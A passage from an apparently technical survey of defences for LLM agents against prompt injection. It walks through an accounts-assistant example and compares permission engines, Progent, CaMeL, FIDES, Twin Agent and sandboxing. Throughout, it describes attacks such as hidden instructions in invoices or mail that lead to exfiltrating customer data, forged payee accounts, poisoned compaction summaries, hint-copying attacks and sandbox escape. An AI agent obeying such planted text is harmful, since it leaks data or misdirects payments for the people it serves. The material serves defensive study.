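                            and the amount is above €500
allow    read_mail          if the mail is in the clerk's inbox
allow    look_up_customer   if the record is the mail sender's own
allow    schedule_payment   if the payee is a registered supplier
                            and the amount is at most €10,000
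refuse   everything else
```

The engine applies the "forbid" rule first, so it refuses a €2,000 payment to a new account even if the payee is a registered supplier. No rule covers sending mail, so the last line refuses it. Hidden text in an invoice therefore cannot make the assistant mail out the customer list during this task. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended refusing by default, because a mistake in a list of permitted actions tends to block something legitimate and a user soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions tends to let something through and nobody may notice.

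Each check by the policy engine adds some delay, and the company must decide what happens when the engine is down. OWASP recommends refusing all calls in that case, which means an outage on a Friday would hold up every supplier's payment.

### The effective permission

The policy engine combines three sets of permitted actions. If U is what the user may do, A what the agent may do and T what the task needs, the effective permission is their intersection:

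E = U ∩ A ∩ T

In the illustrative figures below, the finance manager uses the same assistant, which is why its payment limit is higher than the clerk's.

| Power | Clerk may | Assistant may | Task needs | Effective permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up customer records | All 10,000 | The 600 with open accounts | 12 of those 600 | Those 12 |
| Schedule a payment | Up to €10,000 | Up to €50,000 | Up to €15,000 | Up to €10,000 |
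| Send mail | To anyone | To customers and suppliers | To nobody | To nobody |

If one of the week's invoices is for €15,000, the assistant cannot pay it for the clerk, and the manager has to make the request. If the formula left out the clerk's own limit, she could use the assistant to spend more than she is authorised to.

*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) extends the intersection to everyone who influenced the action. In its example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from Ben's report, and the software allows the update only if both of them may make it. The paper proves that an attacker cannot gain authority by influencing the action, provided that the system correctly records everyone whose text influenced the model. It makes no claim about how much useful work the agent could still do. In an accounts office, that might be very little, because suppliers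 have no authority to schedule payments, so the rule taken literally would refuse every payment based on a supplier's invoice. The company would have to delegate some authority to suppliers, which the design describes but does not yet support in operation.

### Task tokens, delegation and agent identity

When the task starts, ordinary software can issue a task token, a signed record of who asked, which agent is acting, what the agent may use and when that permission ends. The token expires when the task ends or times out, or when the clerk cancels it. If the assistant has no open task at night, an attacker whose mail arrives overnight has no permission to exploit. Expiry does not help against a hostile invoice that the assistant reads during the task.

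The assistant may also hand part of its work to another agent, such as one that summarises long emails. The token for that agent should cover reading one email and nothing else. If P₀ is the assistant's permission and each further agent receives P₁, P₂ and so on, delegation should satisfy

P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ …

so that no agent can pass on more than it holds. OWASP recommends that the policy engine check the whole chain instead of leaving each agent to check its own link, and that engineers limit the chain's length. A gap remains if a model writes the delegation request, because the token may be valid in form and still authorise something the task never required.

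Each agent also needs its own identity, which other software can verify cryptographically. If the assistant used the clerk's login, nobody could tell from the log which of them had made a payment. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID provides such identities and lets administrators create many agents from one template, then shut them all down by disabling the template. Microsoft also blocks these agents from holding organisation-wide privileges. But verifying an identity only confirms who acted, so the check would still pass if the assistant were following a fraudster's instructions.

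In October 2026 Microsoft announced Dynamic Permissions, which combines several of these measures. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray*, an agent receives only the permissions an approved task needs, for as long as the task needs them, and cannot obtain permissions its user lacks. Employees keep their own access. A related feature narrows an agent's permissions when signs of risk appear. For example, an expenses agent that encounters suspicious instructions and attempts an unrelated action could lose permission to approve expenses but still be able to review them. The article gives no figures for attacks stopped or legitimate work refused.

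### Letting a model write the policy

Writing a policy by hand for every request would often take longer than doing the work. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the policy and ordinary software enforce it. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The initial policy permits only a search for that email. Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack, so the policy-writing model proposes to permit reading mail and posting messages. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule permits sending mail, so the software blocks the attempt and the agent finishes the summary.

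The risk is that injected text may also persuade the model that writes the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result may lead Progent to relax its own rules during an update. Shi and colleagues' design addresses this in two ways. The model decides whether an update might be necessary before it sees the tool's result. If it then proposes a new policy, an SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the new policy with the old one. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. The new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

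A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change to the policy needs approval unless it only removes permissions, so permissions can only shrink between approvals. Swapping one payee for another needs approval even though it leaves the policy no larger than before.

With GPT-4o as the model, Progent cut the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo from 39.9% for an unprotected agent to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, another public test collection, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, and only 6% of policy updates required approval.

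In these tests, however, the software approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well GPT-4o writes policies more than it reflects the solver's guarantee, which holds only between approvals. Most of the reduction came from the initial policy, which the model writes before it has seen any untrusted content. That policy alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

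Independent tests confirm that Progent blocks most attacks but cast doubt on how well it preserves the agent's usefulness. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), standard attacks succeeded against Progent 4.2% of the time, and a hand-written attack adapted to it succeeded 2.6% of the time. But with Progent, the share of tasks completed fell from 47.5% to 20.8% in the Slack scenarios and from 56.3% to 28.5% in the office scenarios, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. These tests used a weaker model than GPT-4o, which may have written worse policies.

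Other measurements of overhead are lower. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that defences that supervise an agent's actions use up to three times the normal amount of computation, although Progent's runs took less time than unprotected ones. On AgentDojo, *AgentSys* (2026) counted 2.60 million tokens for Progent and 6.09 million for CaMeL, a rival design. These results vary so much that a company would have to measure the overhead on its own tasks.

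### When software summarises the request

A policy derived from the user's request depends on an accurate record of that request. When a conversation grows too long for a model to process, the surrounding software has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the programming agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Every time, the software inserted the summary as if the user had written it, in the place where Progent looks for the user's request.

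In one example, a user asks a banking agent what she spent in March. A transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent refuses the payment because her question does not call for one. The summary then lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work, and Progent uses the summary to derive a new policy that permits the transfer. In 100 tests with a small model writing the summaries, the attacker's action succeeded 31 times with Progent and 33 times without it.

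The company could avoid this by keeping the first policy for the whole session, but the agent would then complete fewer later tasks. Fei and colleagues found that an agent with a frozen policy completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when Progent wrote a policy for each request. Better summaries help only partly, because leading models marked injected instructions as suspicious but seldom marked false data. In one test, a user had stated the right payee and later asked the agent to pay the rent, while a forged notice gave a different account. The policy derived from the summary allowed payment to the forged account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while a policy derived from the user's own words never allowed it.

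The remedy is to give the agent and the policy writer different texts. Software attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message on arrival and preserves the messages unchanged through the compaction. The agent reads the summary, while the policy writer receives only the tagged messages, complete and in order. If a message is missing or altered, the software installs an empty policy, and the agent can do nothing. In 40 attacked sessions, none of the attacker's actions succeeded while the agent read the summary, and the design also withstood eight adaptive attacks. An attacker who tampers with the record can still stop the agent from working. The design also does not protect a clerk who pastes in a checklist from a forum, because it treats pasted text as the user's own.

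### Separating proposal, permission and execution

Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one, because no single accident or deception can open it. Jing applies this idea to agents that run commands on a computer. A planner proposes an action, a policy gate decides whether to allow it, an executor carries it out only after rechecking the approval, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate applies 17 fixed rules and uses no language model.

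To test the design, Jing collected 313 cases, including 54 legitimate operations and 117 working attempts to disguise a forbidden command.

| Configuration | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Legitimate operations refused |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Simple gate that matches the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full four-role design | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same design inside a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

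The permission layer alone let almost a third of the attacks through, and the sandbox produced the last large reduction in successful attacks. Many of the successful attacks referred to a protected file by an alternative name or reached it through another program, and the gate did not recognise it. A rule about a call's arguments works only if the software can identify what those arguments refer to. Such rules work better for the accounts assistant, because an amount or an account number is much harder to disguise than a file path.

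The design completed 48 of the 54 legitimate operations. The gate refused none of them, but the sandbox blocked the other six because they required changes to a temporary folder that the gate allowed the agent to change and the sandbox did not.

Jing also found weaknesses in how the system handled approvals. In an early version, an attacker could get a harmless file approved and then replace its contents, and the executor would run the new version. When each approval was tied to the file's exact contents, the system blocked 90.3% of attacks on approvals, up from 61.3%. Making each approval valid only once raised the blocking of reused approvals from 77.8% to 100%. With both controls, the accounts assistant could use an approval to pay Brandt Paper €1,240 only for that payment, and only once.

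The gate added little overhead. It used no tokens, and a check took 4 to 6 milliseconds with an empty log. Searching for the oldest entry in a log of 50,000 lines took 676 milliseconds at first and 228 after Jing rewrote the search. The main reservation is that one researcher built both the gate and the test, on one machine, so the percentages may not hold for attackers who use other methods.

### The assistant pays the wrong supplier

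OWASP notes that authorisation rules define "what is permitted, not what is wise". Suppose the company also buys from a firm called Brandt Print, and the assistant reads Brandt Paper's invoice but schedules the €1,240 payment to Brandt Print, using the account the company normally uses for that firm. The policy engine allows the payment because the clerk and the assistant may both pay suppliers, the task is to pay suppliers, and the amount is well below the limit.

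The clerk asked the assistant to pay the week's invoices and left the details to the documents, so a policy that allowed only the correct payments would have had to contain the details she had asked the assistant to find. If she had typed the supplier's name and the amount, software could have limited the policy to that one payment to Brandt Paper. Permission to pay Brandt Print would then have gone beyond the least privilege for the job.

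Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove a general version of this point. Two tasks can involve the same people, permissions and pair of authorised actions, but require different actions from that pair. A rule based only on people and permissions cannot determine which action to take, because that depends on the user's goal or on the model's interpretation of it.

An attacker can exploit this gap. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* reports that all the defences it tested, including Progent, failed against attacks that work on the agent's reasoning without breaking a set rule. Shi and colleagues excluded two such tasks from their tests, in which planted text steers the agent towards a different but genuine hotel. They considered these attacks outside Progent's scope because even a person could not tell the false information from the true. Their 1.0% therefore doesn't measure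 how often a supplier could get the assistant to choose the wrong payee.

Forged data has a mathematical limit of its own. Let p_L be the probability that a policy admits the account number in a legitimate invoice, and p_A the probability that it admits the one in a forgery. Fei and colleagues prove that, for any system that sees only the text and not who wrote it,

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

The right-hand side measures how distinguishable legitimate and forged texts are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). If a fraudster copies the format of real invoices perfectly, the value is 0, and the system must admit his account number as often as a real one.

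The company can get around this limit by checking payments against records that the fraudster cannot write to. It could require every payment to match an open purchase order and the account number in its supplier register. That would catch both the forgery and the payment to Brandt Print, unless Brandt Print had an open order for €1,240. It would not help with a bill that never had a purchase order, such as one for an emergency repair, or with an order for goods that nobody needed. For mistakes that stay within the rules, the company has to rely on limits on total payments and on people noticing the mistakes.

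### Many narrow agents or one broad one

A company could build a separate agent for each kind of work, with only the permissions for that work. An agent that can look up customers but cannot send mail cannot leak the customer list by itself. The company would then have more policies to maintain, and somebody would have to choose an agent for each request. OWASP notes that this person may pick one with too many permissions.

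Shi and colleagues compared a single agent with a group of six specialised agents under a coordinator on the AgentDojo tasks. Even without Progent, both attack success and task completion were slightly lower for the group. The researchers suggest that this division hampers coordination but also keeps attacks from spreading. Jing's mismatched folders show another drawback of dividing the work, since two sets of rules can disagree at each boundary between components.

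Dividing work among agents protects little if they act on each other's requests without checking them. Suppose one agent reads the clerk's mail and another schedules payments. If the payment agent accepts whatever the mail agent passes on, a fraudster only needs to manipulate the mail agent. Jing cites an industry analysis with a similar warning, that agents can bypass the separation of duties by routing approvals through one another. The payment agent's enforcement point therefore has to check the clerk's authority and the task independently.

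OWASP's compromise is to separate at least the permissions whose misuse would do severe harm. For the accounts assistant, that probably means a separate agent for payments, and perhaps another for looking up more than a few records. A separate agent for drafting replies to customers would help much less, as long as it can see only the record of the customer it is answering.

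## Keeping untrusted content away from powerful actions

A payment policy checks who made the request, which tool the assistant would use and how much money is involved, but usually not what the assistant has just read. Yet a payment request is riskier if the assistant made it after reading an email from a stranger. Engineers can limit what the assistant can do once it has read untrusted content, or they can keep that content away from the model that can take powerful actions.

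### Which combinations are dangerous

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The accounts assistant has all three because it looks up customers, reads strangers' mail and sends mail.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this weakness. One set of GitHub tools could read public issues, which are problem reports that anyone can file. It could also read private repositories and publish pull requests. An attacker could therefore file an issue that led an agent to copy private material into a public pull request. Most suppliers responded to such findings by blocking the route by which data could leave. Those routes are hard to list in full, because even a tool that only loads an image or displays a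 link can send out stolen data in the web address. Users also create the same weakness when they connect tools from different suppliers, and then no single supplier can fix it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
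- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must work under supervision, such as human approval. For the accounts assistant, the company could drop A by accepting mail only from trusted senders, drop B by blocking access to customer records and the payment system, or restrict C by sending mail only to trusted recipients. Each choice removes something the clerk uses. Meta also allows an agent to switch configurations during a session. For example, it may browse the web first and gain access to internal systems later, once software has permanently switched off its external communication.

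David C quotes a simpler rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's level. A model reading a stranger's mail therefore can't use the company's privileged tools, because the stranger isn't allowed to use them.

The three rules can lead to different results for the same system. Suppose the company sets up a version of the assistant that reads a mailbox for invoices and schedules payments, but cannot look up customers or send mail. This version passes Willison's test, which concerns only data theft. If the payment system counts as sensitive, it has all three properties in Meta's rule, so a person has to approve each payment. Under the rule David C quotes, it may not schedule payments at all after opening an invoice, because the people who write to that mailbox have no right to schedule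 payments.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed Meta's rule because it covers harmful changes as well as theft. But in a discussion of the article, posting as simonw, he objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, although an assistant with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm without private data. A developer who took "sensitive systems" to mean confidential records would let the invoice assistant pay without supervision. Meta's text is more cautious than the diagram was, because it presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute for it.

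The rule David C quotes closes this gap, but if the company took it literally, it would block every payment based on a supplier's invoice, as Conflux would. The practical solution is to have one model read the invoice and a different model act.

### One model reads and another acts

Willison proposed a design of this kind in 2023. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes it as two models and an orchestrator, which is ordinary software that passes work between them. The privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and uses the tools, but never sees untrusted content. The quarantined model reads that content and has no tools.

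Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to tell her manager when Brandt Paper will deliver. The privileged model requests the delivery date from the supplier's latest mail. The quarantined model extracts the date from the mail, and the orchestrator stores it under the name $DATE. The privileged model receives only that name. It requests a mail to the manager with $DATE in the text, and the orchestrator inserts the actual value when it sends the mail. An instruction hidden in the supplier's mail can alter the quarantined model's output, but that model cannot send anything.

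Many tasks are easier if the acting model may read a summary of the mail, but an attacker can then use the summary to influence that model. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested such a design on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents. They ran 22,899 different attack mails from a public contest against a single agent using GPT-5 mini, and the agent sent an unauthorised mail in 649 cases. They then ran those 649 attacks against three defences. One kept the single agent but turned each mail into a structured message with fixed fields for the sender, subject, summary and action items. Another used a reader that could only store summaries and an actor that could send mail but saw only the summaries.

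| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, of 649 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Structured messages, single agent | 92 | 14.18% |
| Separate reader and actor | 2 | 0.31% |
| Both | 0 | 0% |

Separation clearly provided most of the protection. However, Cheng and Tsao did not adapt the attacks to their defence. The contestants had written them for an agent that both read and sent mail, so they had no reason to try to make a reader pass instructions to an actor. Even so, injected content appeared in 63.7% of the reader's summaries in the full design. A filter searched the summaries for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and familiar attack phrases, but during the test it only recorded what it found, without blocking it. The actor therefore received a good deal of the attackers' material but did not act on it.

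The baseline also makes the defences look slightly more effective than they are. Each of the 649 attacks had succeeded once against the unprotected agent, but because a model's answers vary, some would probably have failed on a second run. Cheng and Tsao do not report how many ordinary tasks the divided agent completed, so their experiment does not show how much the separation would hinder a finance office's work.

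### Running one hostile mail through CaMeL

The model that takes actions is safer if it finishes planning before any model reads the untrusted content. In the simplest version, it writes a fixed list of tool calls based on the user's request alone, and software refuses any call not on the list. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, extends this by having the privileged model write a complete program, which calls a quarantined model wherever it has to process untrusted text. Software labels the data with its origin and who may see it.

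Suppose the clerk types "Send my manager a summary of today's mail from Brandt Paper". The mail contains a hidden instruction to look up all 10,000 customers and send the list to an outside address. In simplified form, the program might be:

```
mail    = read_mail(sender = "Brandt Paper", date = today)
summary = reader("Summarise this mail", mail)
send_mail(to = manager, body = summary)
```

1. The privileged model writes these three lines from the clerk's request. It has not seen the mail and will not see it.
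2. The software runs the first line, stores the mail and labels it untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the mail and, at worst, obeys the hidden instruction. It has no lookup tool and no mail tool, so all it can do is return a false summary. The software gives the summary the same untrusted label as the mail.
4. Before the last line runs, the software checks the call against the company's policy. The recipient comes from the clerk's request, so the software sends the mail.

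The attacker cannot get the customer list, because no line of the program looks up customers and the hidden text cannot add one. The attacker can still write the summary, though, and if it includes a claim that Brandt Paper has moved to a new bank, the manager may act on that claim himself.

The labels matter when a program takes an important value from the mail. If the clerk had asked for a reply "to the address given in the mail", the attacker would have chosen the recipient without changing any of the program's steps. A policy can block such a call because the address is labelled untrusted.

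In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL, a rival to their own design, on AgentDojo with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the attacks succeeded, compared with 41.5% against an unprotected agent. But CaMeL completed only 30.9% of the ordinary tasks, while the unprotected agent completed 61.9%. To save computation, Hu and colleagues had cut the number of attempts allowed to the privileged model from ten to three. They put the completion rate in CaMeL's original paper at about 35%, so the lower limit explains only a small part of the loss.

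The evaluation used AgentDojo's standard attack without adapting it to CaMeL. The lack of adaptation matters less than it would for a detector, because better wording does not help an attacker whose text never reaches the planning model. An adapted attack would target the values the program passes from one step to the next, whereas AgentDojo's attacks are mostly designed to add steps.

Better models will recover only some of the tasks lost under CaMeL, because its plan cannot depend on what the tools return. CaMeL cannot handle a clerk's request to read the morning's mail and deal with whatever the suppliers need.

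### Letting the powers fall as the model reads

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) built at Microsoft and describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the model plan one step at a time and uses labels to determine what it may still do. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. When a model or program combines x and y into a new text z, the software works out the labels of z:

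z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the clerk and her manager are allowed to read both a price list and a customer's statement. Brandt Paper is also allowed to read the price list, and the customer is also allowed to read the statement. If the assistant uses both documents to write a text, only the clerk and her manager are allowed to read it.

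A policy engine checks the labels before every tool call. For a consequential action such as a payment, it can require that the model chose the action in a trusted context, that is, before any untrusted text entered its input. For an outgoing message it can require

recipients ⊆ readers(contents)

A stranger might still trigger a message under this second rule, but the message could not include a customer's statement if the recipient had no right to it. The rule prevents only direct copying, so if the assistant writes to a supplier only when a certain customer has paid, the supplier can still infer the payment from the message's arrival.

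Much like the two-model design, FIDES replaces untrusted results with named variables, but its planning model may open a variable when it has to. The planner's whole context then becomes untrusted, and the policy engine refuses consequential actions from that point on. This is close to the rule that David C quotes, except that software enforces it. The planner can also have a quarantined model answer a question in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, which leaves hardly any room for an instruction. A company may then decide to let the planner act on the answer, although an attacker can still make the answer wrong.

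In AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent using GPT-4o. With FIDES but no policy checks, 21 succeeded, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and continuing. With the checks on, AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected these and discounted them all, leaving none. One of their reasons was that an attack had only altered a text without changing the agent's actions. A manager who relies on that text might still count the attack as a success.

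Costa and colleagues used one standard attack, the most effective in AgentDojo against GPT-4o, and did not adapt it to FIDES. Their test also left out the restricted answers. Its cost in ordinary tasks varied widely with the kind of work:

| Ordinary tasks completed with GPT-4o | Unprotected agent | Labels and checks, nothing hidden | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
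| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES lost nearly half the tasks in banking, the set closest to the accounts assistant's work. Many of these tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. In 43.8% of banking tasks, the right steps depended on what the agent read, compared with 5% of office tasks. Other losses occurred because the model handled variables poorly, and using o1, a stronger model, raised completion of travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

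Hiding data can also make a decision worse without breaking any rule. In one task, a user asked the agent to change her password if it saw a suspicious transaction. The agent never opened the transaction descriptions and judged by the amounts alone. It picked a large one and changed the password. The policy engine allowed this because the context was still trusted.

### How to count the lost tasks

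Comparisons like these may make the protected agents look worse than they are. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that companies seldom let an unprotected agent take consequential actions without a person approving each one. A fair test should therefore compare what each agent can do without approvals. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of the tasks without needing any approval, and FIDES completed 50.1%.

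Kolluri and colleagues, who also work at Microsoft, built Prudentia on top of FIDES. Prudentia's model has access to the labels and policies, so it can look for a permitted route instead of attempting actions that will be refused. It completed 59.1% of tasks without approval. In a second test collection, WASP, the agent had to comment on or upvote web posts that contained injected instructions. Attackers diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website, but never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, because upvoting a post doesn't require reading it.

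How FIDES affects the finance office depends on how the office handles payments now. If the clerk already approves every payment, FIDES reduces her work. If she accepts the risk of letting the assistant pay small invoices unattended, she will mainly notice that the assistant no longer completes some tasks.

### Narrower designs for narrower jobs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent that relies on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend deciding what the agent is for and restricting it accordingly. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six patterns that apply this principle to different degrees.

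| Pattern | How it works | What a hostile mail can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of ready-made actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the model, which does not read the mail |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change the contents of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about itself |
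| Two models | The acting model handles untrusted values by name only | Falsify a value |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program in advance, as in CaMeL | Falsify a value that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request from the model's input once the model has turned it into a query | Not covered, because the pattern targets harmful text in the request itself |

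If the clerk only wants the assistant to find this month's invoices and forward them to a colleague, map-reduce is enough. A separate model instance reads each mail and answers yes or no, and software collects the mails marked yes. An attacker can get a hostile mail forwarded as an invoice, but could have done the same by attaching a real invoice. The company gives up very little, because the job doesn't need a model that can both read mail and choose actions.

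Context minimisation is the only pattern in the list designed for text that the user pastes in. In the example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to get a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database search, and the software deletes the request before the model writes its answer. The pattern would not protect the clerk who pastes a checklist from a forum, because the harmful step in the checklist is itself a request for an action.

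### Passing a short hint to the acting model

Some tasks do not fit any narrow pattern. A coding agent that fixes bugs has to run the code, look at the result and change its approach, and the bug report may come from a stranger. Hu and colleagues tested a strict two-model design on 232 such fixes. It let nothing pass from the model that read untrusted content to the model that acted, and it completed none of the fixes.

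In the Twin Agent design, a Safe Agent that can take privileged actions receives short hints based on untrusted text but never sees the text itself. The hints come from an Explore Agent, which reads everything, including the untrusted text, but cannot take privileged actions. The Explore Agent also sees what the Safe Agent has done so far, and before each step it may send a hint of up to 100 characters about what to do next. A detector checks every hint and blocks suspicious ones. The hints can be short because the two agents already share most of the context.

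With GPT-5.2, Twin Agent completed 62.5% of the repairs and no standard attack succeeded. The unprotected agent completed 61.2%, and 97.0% of attacks succeeded against it. Twin Agent cost roughly twice as much to run in this test. On AgentDojo, with a limit of 200 characters, Twin Agent completed 62.9% of tasks and 0.1% of attacks succeeded. Completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7% in the Slack tasks, but gains in travel and banking offset this in the average.

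Unlike the other experiments, this one included an attack adapted to the defence. Hu and colleagues had a language model search for short hints that might persuade the Safe Agent to do harm. They then added text to the fault report telling the Explore Agent to copy such a hint word for word, and in single-step tests it complied every time. In tests of whole repairs, a malicious hint got past the detector in 57 of 232 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of the 232 (4.7%). When they reran those 11 cases five times each, no attack succeeded again, so the defence's failures seem to have been partly due to chance, though an attacker can also send the same text more than once.

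The reader in Cheng and Tsao's OpenClaw result is just as exposed to the copying attack, in which an email contains instructions for what to write in the summary, and their summaries had no 100-character limit. The zero in their table covers only the older attacks, because nobody has yet tried this one on their design.

Twin Agent does not guarantee safety. It relies on the observation that usually only long injections succeed against recent models, and a longer hint led to both more completed repairs and more successful attacks. CaMeL and FIDES complete fewer tasks, but their protection does not depend on how persuasive the attacker's text is, as long as the labels and policies are right.

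### An invoice with the attacker's account number

Suppose a fraudster has broken into Brandt Paper's mailbox and sends the clerk an invoice for €450, an illustrative amount that is below the cap on payments to new accounts. The goods and the price are right, but the account number is his own. The invoice contains no hidden instruction. The clerk asks the assistant to pay it, and the privileged model writes:

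```
mail    = read_mail(sender = "Brandt Paper", latest)
invoice = reader("Find the amount, due date and account", mail)
schedule_payment(invoice.amount, invoice.account, invoice.due_date)
```

Every step runs as planned. The quarantined model correctly returns the account number printed on the invoice, and the money goes to the fraudster. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed plan leaves the inputs to its tool calls open to manipulation, and this attack requires only a false input.

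Most of the designs in this section would let the payment through. A structured message has a legitimate field for an account number, and the filter in the OpenClaw study did not check for one. An international bank account number has at most 34 characters, so it fits within Twin Agent's limit of 100. Willison's test does not apply, because no private data leaves the company.

Labels can stop the payment if the policy covers the right argument. Costa and colleagues describe a messaging tool that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message. The payment tool could likewise require a trusted account number and accept an untrusted amount up to a limit. The software would then refuse the third line of the program, because the account number came from an email. It would not have to judge whether the invoice was genuine, which Fei and colleagues prove is impossible when the forgery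 is perfect.

That rule also refuses every honest invoice handled in this way. To pay anyone, the program has to take the account number from the company's supplier register, using the supplier's name from the clerk's request:

```
account = supplier_register("Brandt Paper")
schedule_payment(invoice.amount, account, invoice.due_date)
```

The payment no longer uses the fraudster's number. He can still inflate the amount, but the money goes to Brandt Paper, which can return it. A supplier not yet in the register has to wait until somebody checks its details another way, such as by telephone.

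The protection depends on the register's labels being accurate. If a colleague updates the register whenever a supplier writes that its bank details have changed, a stranger's account number can get in through an untrusted message and then be treated as trusted data. Costa and colleagues describe a more detailed integrity label that would reveal this, because it lists everyone who could have contributed to a value, but most company databases don't keep such a record for each field.

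Prudentia creates a similar gap by letting a user endorse untrusted data, which the software then treats as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten harmless tasks, where one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. If the clerk endorses the email with the forged invoice in the same way, everything in that email becomes trusted, including the fraudster's account number, and the original program can pay him.

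## Isolating the environment in which the model's actions run

In every design so far, the accounts assistant acts through tool calls, and software can check each call. Suppose the company also lets the model write and run short programs to add up figures in the spreadsheets that suppliers attach. Once a program is running, it can open files, start other programs and connect to the internet without making another tool call, so the policy engine checks only the call that started it.

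Engineers can isolate the program by restricting what its environment contains. A permission rule might forbid the program to read the clerk's saved passwords, but the software enforcing the rule has to recognise the attempt. An isolated program runs where there are no saved passwords to read. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, the gate often missed a protected file under another name, but a sandbox stopped most of the attacks that got past it. The drawback of isolation is that legitimate tasks can't use the missing files either.

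*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses "isolation" more broadly, to mean every separation that a system's structure enforces, including the one between a user's text and the owner's instructions. One of its five boundaries is the point where a model's decisions become real actions. Jing, Hu and colleagues find that defences there increasingly aim at containment as well as prevention.

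### What stands between a program and its host

To open a file or send data, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the central part of the operating system. In a process sandbox, the kernel refuses some of these calls. An ordinary container gives the program its own view of files and other programs but shares a kernel with everything else on the machine. The program can still communicate with the kernel that enforces its restrictions, according to the gVisor project's documentation. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for agents on the Kubernetes platform, states that one flaw in that kernel is enough for an escape.

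gVisor places a second kernel in between. Its main component, the Sentry, handles the program's system calls itself and does not pass them on to the host's kernel, although it makes some calls of its own. An attacker who takes over the Sentry still has to break through another layer to reach the host, according to gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*. The extra work takes time. In the healthcare deployment that *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and slowed sequential file reads by 20% to 40%. The agents hardly suffered, because each answer from the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds anyway.

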